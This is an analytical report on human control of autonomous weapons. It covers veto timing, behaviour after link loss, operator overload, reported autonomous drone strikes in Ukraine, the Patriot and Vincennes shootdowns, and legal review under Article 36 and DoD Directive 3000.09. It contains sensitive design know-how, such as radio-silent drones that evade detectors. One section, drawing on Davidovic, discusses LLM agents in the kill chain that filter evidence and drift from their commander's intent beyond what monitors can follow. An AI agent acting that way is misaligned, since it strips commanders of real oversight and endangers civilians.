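With an operator-supervised weapon, the limits set before launch need not be the last safeguard. Whether the operator can really stop an attack depends on distance and speed. Suppose a drone is 800 metres from its target, flies at 40 metres a second, and alerts its operator that it is about to attack. It will arrive in 20 seconds. A veto takes 17:

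1. The alert reaches the operator's screen (2 seconds).
2. The operator notices it (3 seconds).
3. The operator judges whether the target is lawful (10 seconds).
4. The abort command reaches the drone (2 seconds).

That leaves three seconds to spare. If the drone raises the alert at 400 metres, it reaches the target ten seconds later, while the operator is still looking at the picture. The operator therefore cannot veto the attack, even though the drone has an abort button.

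If three drones flying at 40 metres a second raise alerts at the same moment, each 800 metres from a different target, the operator can stop only one. The operator notices all three alerts after five seconds and finishes judging the first after 15, in time to veto that attack. The second judgement ends at 25 seconds, five seconds after the other two drones have struck. Vetoing *n* simultaneous attacks takes 7 + 10*n* seconds, so the drones would have to raise their alerts at least 680 metres from their targets for the operator to veto one attack, 1,080 metres for two and 1,480 metres for all three.

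Engineers can give the operator more time in several ways. A better camera might recognise the target from further away. A drone that flew at 20 metres a second would take 40 seconds to cover the 800 metres, enough for all three vetoes, but it would be easier to shoot down. They could also make the drone circle for 20 seconds between raising the alert and diving. This would add time without requiring approval for each attack, though a vehicle might drive under trees in the meantime. How well the operator uses the extra time depends heavily on the display and on what else the operator has to do.

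Like the Phalanx, the American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems let their crews switch quickly from automatic operation to human control, as CNAS notes.

### The radio link and what happens without it

Without a radio link, no one can veto an attack, watch live video, recall the drone or change its search area. CNAS notes that a data link could have solved the problem with LOCAAS, but would have cost more and introduced new vulnerabilities. An enemy can jam a link, try to take it over, or use its transmissions to find the drone.

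This last danger gives designers a reason to leave the link out even where nobody is jamming. Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that a new autonomous version of Russia's Molniya attack drone might evade conventional drone detectors. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals. One compromise is a drone that receives commands but transmits nothing. Its operator could still recall it, but would have no video to show when a recall was needed.

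If a weapon has a link, its designers must decide what it does when the link fails. The main options all have serious drawbacks.

| When the link fails, the weapon | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps searching and attacking | Jamming does not end the mission | Jamming removes the veto |
| Attacks only a target that the operator has already marked | A person selected the target | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive |
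| Circles until the link returns | The operator keeps the veto | It burns fuel and is exposed to enemy fire |
| Flies home or lands | It attacks nothing unsupervised | The enemy can defeat it by jamming, and may capture it |
| Disarms itself and crashes | The danger from the warhead ends soonest | The force loses the drone, which may fall on someone |

A force that expects heavy jamming will tend to prefer drones that continue an attack after losing their link, because an enemy with a transmitter can blunt an attack by any other kind. But the operator of such a drone loses the veto when it is jammed, as the force expects it to be. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that once a drone is jammed, the only human inputs that still have any effect are those made before launch. A commander who authorises such a drone should therefore choose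 its area, duration and targets as if there were no link.

American policy has allowed this choice. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which CNAS quotes, called for weapons that complete their attacks in the time the commander intended and otherwise "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input". A weapon without a link cannot seek input, so it would have to stop when its time ran out. But CNAS stresses that the directive does not require anyone to be in or on the loop throughout an attack. Senior officials approve or reject novel uses of autonomy instead. Some advocates of "meaningful" human control want people to be able to deactivate a weapon at every step, which would rule out a drone that keeps attacking after it loses its link.

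### Abort and self-neutralisation

A weapon can still cause harm after it receives an abort command. In the example above, the command arrives when the drone is three seconds and 120 metres from its target. The drone must check that the command is genuine, because the enemy could send a false one. Then it has to pull up or disarm its warhead. If it is already in a steep dive, it may be unable to pull up, and even a disarmed drone can kill whoever it lands on. If it does pull up, it is still carrying explosives and has less battery left, so its designers need to have planned somewhere safe for it to go.

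Testers should therefore measure the last moment when an abort can prevent harm, which is earlier than the last moment when the drone can receive one. If this drone needed four seconds to pull out of its dive, the operator's three spare seconds would not be enough for the veto to prevent harm.

A self-neutralising weapon makes itself harmless without a command, for instance when its search time runs out or when it lands without exploding. A self-destruct charge does this quickly and keeps the electronics from the enemy, but it can injure people nearby. A fuse that stops working when its battery dies makes the weapon harmless without an explosion, but whoever finds the weapon cannot tell whether the battery is dead.

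### Several weapons for one operator

Much of the appeal of autonomous weapons is that one person can launch and watch many of them, but the veto example shows why that number is limited. The operator is busy with the first alert for 15 seconds, so they can veto a second drone's attack only if its alert comes at least seven seconds after the first.

Suppose each drone raises an alert every ten minutes on average, at random moments. With six drones to an operator, about 6% of alerts come too soon after another one. The share rises to about 20% with 20 drones and about 44% with 50. Longer queues would push these figures up somewhat. Enemy convoys would also raise them, because several drones over the same road will tend to raise their alerts together.

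The strain is greatest with a swarm, a group of drones that share information and coordinate their movements. CNAS expects such weapons to divide up targets after launch and make up for losses, so a force can fire fewer of them. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the AI company Anthropic announced in September that it had stopped a Russian group from using its coding tool to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones.

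Sharing information can also spread errors. If one drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and shares its position, others may converge on it before an operator has judged the first alert. Designers could require each drone to confirm the target with its own camera, but drones running the same software may well make the same mistake. The limits that suit a swarm apply to the whole group: a shared area, a cap on the total number of attacks, a minimum gap between them, and one abort command that stops every drone. A gap of 15 seconds would let the operator in the example judge each attack in turn, but the swarm would lose much of the speed that makes it hard to defend against.

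### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had used fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. He said that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator mode", with no video and no connection to an operator (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

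Kokhanovskyy, an industry figure, described this test in public, but there is only his word that it took place. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and probably will not, since officially it fields no such weapons and forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. The deaths are an inference from the bodies and wrecked truck that piloted drones found afterwards. Because the area was heavily contested, another weapon could have hit them.

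It is also uncertain whether this was the first case, as some headlines reported. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) describes a United Nations panel's finding that Turkish-made drones in Libya were programmed so they could attack without a data connection to an operator. It is unclear from the panel's report whether the drones killed anyone.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the people who launched the quadcopters could limit the place, the time and the number of drones, and battery life also limited the search. The phrase "everything it sees" suggests there was no useful limit on target type. Protecting civilians would then have depended entirely on there being none in the area, which is a control on the environment in Boulanin and colleagues' scheme. Without video, nobody could have noticed if civilians were present.

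### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from the same day, gave a toll of two dead and nine injured, and cited the regional governor as saying that the drone had hit the station's grounds.

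The claim that the drone chose its own target came seven weeks later, in a New York Times investigation that cited Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said operators had sent the drone, a Molniya, towards the station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks had picked the final aim point. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

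Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code specifying the kinds of object the drone would attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs. The newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

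The computer alone is weak evidence that the drone was autonomous, because a semi-autonomous drone could carry the same one. The missing antennas and the radio silence are better evidence that nobody was steering. Only the code is direct evidence of what the drone would select, and what the public knows about it comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. That is one expert's judgement, and it covers only Russian drones.

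Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, the label "fully autonomous" is debatable. American policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person selected the specific group of targets and the weapon only chose among them. CNAS's example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles a person has chosen. Each munition then picks its own vehicle. It is unclear from the reports whether the Molniya could attack only the tanks at that one station, which would make it similar to the CBU-105, or would have attacked any propane tank it came across, which would make it autonomous.

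By the Ukrainian account, the drone was heading for its intended target when it hit a building and killed the three people. The software had not mistaken them for a target, so a more accurate recogniser would not have saved them. A pilot with live video might have steered around the building or broken off the attack. A fuse that armed only at the end of a clear approach might have prevented the explosion, depending on how close the drone was to its target. The surest precaution would have been to avoid sending it across an inhabited neighbourhood.

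Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave little evidence, such as operator logs or video, of what they did. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia gave Ukrainian investigators a good deal of evidence, but the drone had no antenna, so it could not have sent the Russian unit that launched it any record of the approach or collision.

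## How displays and shared tasks affect an operator's judgement

An abort button and time to press it are of little use to an operator who cannot tell whether the target is the right one. Operators learn about a target mostly from a screen, and designers decide what the screen shows. If it shows only the machine's conclusion, the operator lacks the information to judge the attack, despite being formally in charge of it.

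Operators can rely on a machine too much or too little. Over-reliance is called automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. In 2003, for example, American crews trusted wrong classifications by their Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly jets. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that was accurate enough to rely on. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes acted against correct data on their own consoles and shot down an airliner.

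### A jet that looked like a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically in code, and fired when they received no answer.

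The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, traces the symbol to the computer's rules. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The jet's transponder, which answers IFF queries, had probably lost power. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

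The crew made an error of commission, and the display made it easy to make. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot screens show the computer's conclusions as icons, so a jet with a dead transponder looked the same as a real missile. If the screen had also listed the evidence, the crew would have seen that the case for firing rested partly on a missing reply, which could have meant only that the transponder had failed. They could also have compared the icon with the raw altitude, speed and path. John Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army's study of how the crews performed, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army has since taught trainees to query the system about its classifications. Because queries take time, the most important evidence should be visible without one.

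The crew's time limited how much evidence they could use, and sources disagree about how long they had. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, which is hardly enough to read a list. The British inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. A simple sign that the track had only just met the criteria might therefore have helped more than a percentage. Percentages look precise but, like the recogniser scores described earlier, can stay high while accuracy falls.

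The same incident shows how a design can cause an error of omission. Some power failures in the Tornado's transponder triggered no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked that the switches were set correctly, and there was no sign of a fault. The airmen could have followed procedures for flying home without a working transponder, but only if they knew it had failed. Calling this bias would be unfair, since they had no other evidence to consult. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a warning that covers every kind of failure, and a test exchange with a ground or air controller after every take-off.

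If a drone contacts its operator only when it finds a target, the operator can't tell whether silence means an empty road or a mud-covered lens. Regular confirmation that the sensors are working would let the operator tell the difference.

### An order to get ready

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot's crew is in the loop, and the system won't attack if the operator does nothing. In automatic mode, the crew is on the loop, and the same inaction lets an attack go ahead.

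After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before each launch. Hawley recounts that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". In early April, radar interference produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In Hawley's reconstruction, it had turned on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the aircraft instead.

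The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure, an error psychologists call mode confusion. The design encouraged it, because an order that sounded like a preparation became an order to fire when the batteries were in a particular mode. A mode indicator on the director's own screen would have helped, although people stop noticing an indicator that seldom changes. A warning tied to the action, such as "Launcher 3 will fire at track 12 as soon as it is ready", would be harder to miss.

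Designers could also change the default so that a launcher coming off standby holds its fire until someone gives a separate order. A crew that forgot the order would not fire at anything, but a real missile might get through before they remembered to give it.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a jet. The system showed their target as a ballistic missile.

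### Boredom and sudden handover

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days in an area with some 60 Patriot units. In that time, the units had to engage nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

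The Patriots succeeded against at least eight of the nine missiles, and probably all of them, so crews had good reason to trust the system when a missile really was coming. They had much less reason to trust it when it classified one of the 41,000 flights as a missile. The board noted that, with millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft, even a very unlikely failure could cause a shootdown.

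Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to watch attentively for hours while nothing unusual happens. A design that leaves operators nothing to do but watch makes this problem worse. Operators stay more alert and keep their skills in use if they have regular work, such as classifying a share of the tracks themselves. An Army briefing in 2003 acknowledged that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

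When the machine cannot handle a situation, the bored operator has to take over, usually in the hardest cases and with the least time. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who have been out of the loop notice trouble later and take longer to act on it, since they first have to work out what is going on. The earlier veto example, which allowed ten seconds for judgement, assumed that the operator was already following the drone.

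People can be slow to act on new information even when it is blunt. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after taking it for an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Like an operator taking over from a computer, the watch captain had to abandon a settled view of the situation and act on a new one, though no computer had handed over control here.

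Operators find it harder to take over from a system that gives no warning until it can no longer handle the task. The system could instead alert the operator when a classification first becomes doubtful, show what has changed, and hold fire if nobody responds. Holding fire suits a drone searching for lorries to attack, but a ship with a missile ten seconds away may need a system that fires if nobody responds.

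### Steady accuracy

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy itself makes people over-rely on automation. The comparison does not quite establish this, because the two kinds of automation differed in both consistency and average accuracy. Consistent performance might lead people to over-rely on a machine even if its accuracy is mediocre.

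It would be a mistake to make a weapon less accurate to keep its operator alert. As an invented example, suppose an accurate weapon misclassifies 10 tracks in every 1,000 and its trusting operator catches two of the errors, so eight get through. If a less accurate weapon misclassifies 100 in every 1,000 and its wary operator catches 70, 30 get through. The wary operator would have to catch 92 to match the trusting one.

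The steady machine becomes dangerous when its accuracy falls without anyone noticing. If dust raises its errors to 100 per 1,000 and the operator still catches only a fifth of them, 80 get through, far more than with the erratic machine. Designers should therefore keep the machine's accuracy and show operators its limits. The screen could show when the weather or terrain is outside the tested range, or how often operators have had to correct the machine that day.

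Hawley's 2007 report describes a series of operational tests in which the Patriot system misclassified aircraft. Operator training never covered these results, and Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", so crews could hardly adjust their trust to account for the faults.

### What the Vincennes's screens showed

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, called it repeatedly on emergency frequencies and got no answer. They fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

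Accounts disagree about what the ship's Aegis combat system displayed. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, published in the Los Angeles Times before the Navy had finished its inquiry, reports that speed and altitude did not appear on the main screen. *Tragedy Without Blame*, also in the Los Angeles Times, says the ship's computer screens clearly showed the crucial data.

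The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used tapes that recorded the flight second by second, along with every button the console operators pressed.

| Information | What the equipment showed | Where the crew could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb | Readouts on individual consoles, but not live on the large screens |
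| Speed | About 380 knots late in the flight | The large screens could display it |
| IFF reply | A code that civilian aircraft use, and once, briefly, a military code | The military code appeared only on a separate IFF panel |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, until the crew entered "F-14" | Aegis could not determine it |

Kahn and colleagues are wrong about the identification. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that identifying the type of aircraft was "still a matter for human judgment". The two newspaper accounts are each partly right, because the correct altitude was available, but only to someone who looked at a console readout.

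The F-14 label came from the IFF panel. An operator had pointed it at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not automatically follow the departing airliner. It picked up a single reply, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, in a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor announced an F-14, and the label went into the system, where it looked as authoritative as a measurement. A sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

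In the last minute, a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The senior air-warfare officer passed the report on without looking at his own readout, and later testified, "I reacted to people". Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats on the large screens and habitually left the readouts to others. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure an attack is coming misperceive information that does not fit that expectation.

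The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the decision, since the aircraft was still approaching the ship and ignoring warnings.

The Vincennes case fits the term "algorithm aversion" only loosely, though it is often used as a textbook example. The crew acted against correct data, but there is no sign that anyone read the altitude and decided the computer was wrong. Some never looked, and the petty officer who should have been looking reported what he expected. More trust in computers would not have helped much if nobody looked at the readout. Crowe recommended studying a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays. An IFF panel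 that followed the selected aircraft would have removed the source of the false label. The system could also have shown where the label came from, as in "F-14: one reply, four minutes ago".

### Distrust, and asking the operator first

True aversion often develops after people see a machine fail. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if one had, people might have died because commanders no longer trusted a system that had succeeded against nearly every real missile.

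All-or-nothing control makes this worse. The Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision, so anyone who doubted one kind of classification had to restrain the whole system. If crews could set it to ask before firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles but leave it automatic against ballistic ones, they could limit its autonomy only where they had lost trust in it. That setting alone would not have saved either jet, because the Patriot crew itself decided to fire on the Tornado, and a false ballistic-missile track led to the loss of the F/A-18.

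The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. Hawley partly agrees, but warns that operators who insist on checking each missile will be overwhelmed when many attack at once.

Asking the operator what the object is before showing the machine's answer can reduce both kinds of error. Kahn and colleagues used this order in their experiment with West Point cadets to see who changed a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice. It makes the operator look at the sensor data, and any disagreement between operator and machine identifies a case that needs a second look. But it takes time that a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile does not have, and people may defend an answer once they have committed to it. The method works best when there is more time, such as when an analyst has an hour to examine a building.

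### When software chooses the evidence

Asking the operator first works only if the operator has evidence not selected by the machine. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that new software agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, leave the operator without such evidence. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. In these agents, the model plans how to reach a goal, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results, and repeats this until it judges the goal met.

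Davidovic gives the example of a commander who tells an AI agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent might detect a patch of blue in footage from three cameras, match it to the hostage's clothes, and then rank the trucks. With older software, programmers had to specify in advance what to look for. It is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, has one at its centre. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

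The argument is that the agent makes judgements before any human sees a choice. It decides when it has enough evidence, which sensor to use next and when to consult a person. It also works out what the commander's words require and which of two conflicting reports to rely on. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as things change. Its memory of earlier missions can alter how much confidence it requires, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. The observer then cannot easily tell whether the agent had relevant information or made a mistake.

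Davidovic proposes that human judgement must, at a minimum, form part of an ordinary explanation of why one target was hit and not another. The combined data usually explain that best. If an agent chose and interpreted the data, the judgement of the person who approved the strike adds little to the explanation. Davidovic concludes that some of these agents cannot justifiably be used in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

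Davidovic argues that an agent which keeps revising its plan may end up far from anything its developers or commander intended, even if people exercised judgement when they designed and tested it. Davidovic also doubts that people monitoring the agent could follow its many rapid decisions without a second AI system. If they used one, they would be judging whether the software was working properly, not whether the target was lawful.

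The most practically important objection is that a person still approves the strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect. The prosecutor signed the papers, but made the mistake because a police officer left out a video that proves the suspect's alibi.

The comparison is a good one, but it may apply too broadly. Commanders, including Rogers, have always depended on staff who choose what to tell them, and few people would say that these commanders exercise no judgement. They can, however, ask a staff officer what was left out and why. Designers could give operators a similar ability by writing fixed rules for when the agent must consult a person and by keeping a record of the reports it discarded. Davidovic also recommends safeguards that no language model interprets. If these safeguards work, they return some of the initiative to people and weaken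 the claim that the risk probably cannot be mitigated.

Returning the work of interpretation to the operator is harder. A list of ten thousand discarded reports would overwhelm the operator with the data that the agent was bought to handle. A brief account of the strongest contrary evidence may be enough, as a single line about the alibi would have been for the prosecutor. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and urges governments to stop treating a person's final approval as the main safeguard. If governments keep the approval step, someone other than the agent that proposed the target should search for evidence that the target is wrong and show the best of it on the same screen as the proposal.

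## Testing and legal review before fielding

Before a commander may use a new weapon, testers measure how it behaves, lawyers decide whether and under what conditions its use is lawful, and in some countries senior officials must also approve it. If the weapon uses a learned recogniser, the lawyers need the testers' figures, and the testers need to know where the force intends to use the weapon, because those figures may be a poor guide to how it behaves anywhere else.

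### The review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to review every new weapon they study, develop, buy or adopt. They must determine whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that applies to them (quoted in *Tackling the "Gremlins Paradox"*, 2014). A reviewer can therefore find a weapon lawful in one setting and unlawful in another.

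The Article 36 duty to review new weapons binds more than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, Israel or India. The United States reviews its weapons anyway. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) says the United States considers the duty customary law, which would bind every state, but Directive 3000.09 bases the review on the Pentagon's own rules. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom judge how thorough the reviews are.

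Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate "in its normal or intended use". The last question is easy to answer for a rifle, which hits what the soldier aims at in any country, but for a drone that recognises vehicles, the answer depends on what counts as normal use. In the earlier example, 92% of the recogniser's flags were right in one district but only 49% in the other. A reviewer who only asked whether the drone could tell tanks from lorries would have approved it for both districts.

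The reviewer can instead approve a weapon with conditions, which the force then writes into its rules of engagement and training. Suppose the reviewer wants at least four flags in five to be right, though the law sets no such figure. With that recogniser, about 8% of the vehicles in the area would have to be military. The commander can apply that condition only if he or she can estimate that share, so the reviewer might do better to limit the drone to roads that civilians have left. Either way, the commander still has to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack, because the reviewer has approved only the weapon.

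### The American procedure

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, although Lawfare, a website on national-security law, describes a widespread belief inside and outside the department that it does. It sets up a series of checks. The vehicle-recognising drone would go through them in this order:

1. *Approval to develop.* Once engineers have a preliminary design, three officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
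2. *Testing.* Engineers check the hardware and software, then test the whole system in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. They look for unexpected behaviour and weaknesses to cyberattack, and confirm that they can quickly reprogram the software with new data.
3. *Approval to field.* Three officials decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the research official's place. By now they need test results, a finished legal review, adequate training, and a way of noticing when conditions change.
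4. *Monitoring.* The service that owns the drone collects data from its use and tests later changes.

The drone would need the second approval even if it were called a prototype, because the directive defines "fielding" as putting a weapon into operational use and expressly includes prototypes.

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior officials' approval. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The third is supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

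These exemptions are a sensible way to save senior officials' time, but a weapon that qualifies for one is not necessarily safe. The Patriot would probably qualify for the second, even though it shot down two friendly jets. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. A commander also needs senior approval before using a weapon approved only for defence to seek out targets.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the two senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need". Read literally, the waiver does not cover testing or legal review, because other parts of the directive require them. Human Rights Watch urged the department to limit its use of waivers and to make the reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

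The directive gives no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. It requires weapons to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds. It is hard to find out what they accept. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, and the outlet's 2026 reporting describes a similar silence.

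### The rewrite and the Senate's provisions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a public announcement of a new version. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

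The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Which aim takes priority will depend on the text of the updated weapons policy. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his further warning that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons, in the hope that host countries would restrict American access to their bases.

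Congress may limit how far the Pentagon can loosen its own rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the bill's provisions on autonomy. The draft would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by reissuing a directive. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require that weapons log the data and logic used to select targets.

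The largest change might come from the Senate text's requirement that operators be able to supervise these systems and intervene in or end an attack. The current directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but does not require a link to the weapon throughout its flight. Read strictly, the Senate text would rule out a drone that finds and attacks targets without a radio link. The effect would depend largely on the final wording and how the Pentagon interpreted it. The committee was not opposed to these weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

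The draft would also make the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. That office may not have enough staff to do this, and the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut its funds by two-thirds.

None of this is law yet. The House and Senate each released a version of the bill on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on regional test hubs, an alternative test pathway for certain programmes, and places to test small drones. Showing that a weapon seldom makes mistakes takes a very large number of trials, a problem that more test sites would help with but no approval procedure can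 solve.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers present a drone with 300 different civilian vehicles, and it attacks none of them. They can then say with 95% confidence that its true rate of wrongful attack is below about 1%, but not that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no wrongful attacks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a true rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a drone with that rate would pass the test roughly one time in twenty.

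The limit for *n* clean trials is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large. The last column below shows the chance of at least one wrongful attack if the weapon encounters 30 civilian vehicles during a search and the true rate equals the limit.

| Clean trials | True rate is below (95% confidence) | Risk in a search that meets 30 civilian vehicles |
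|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
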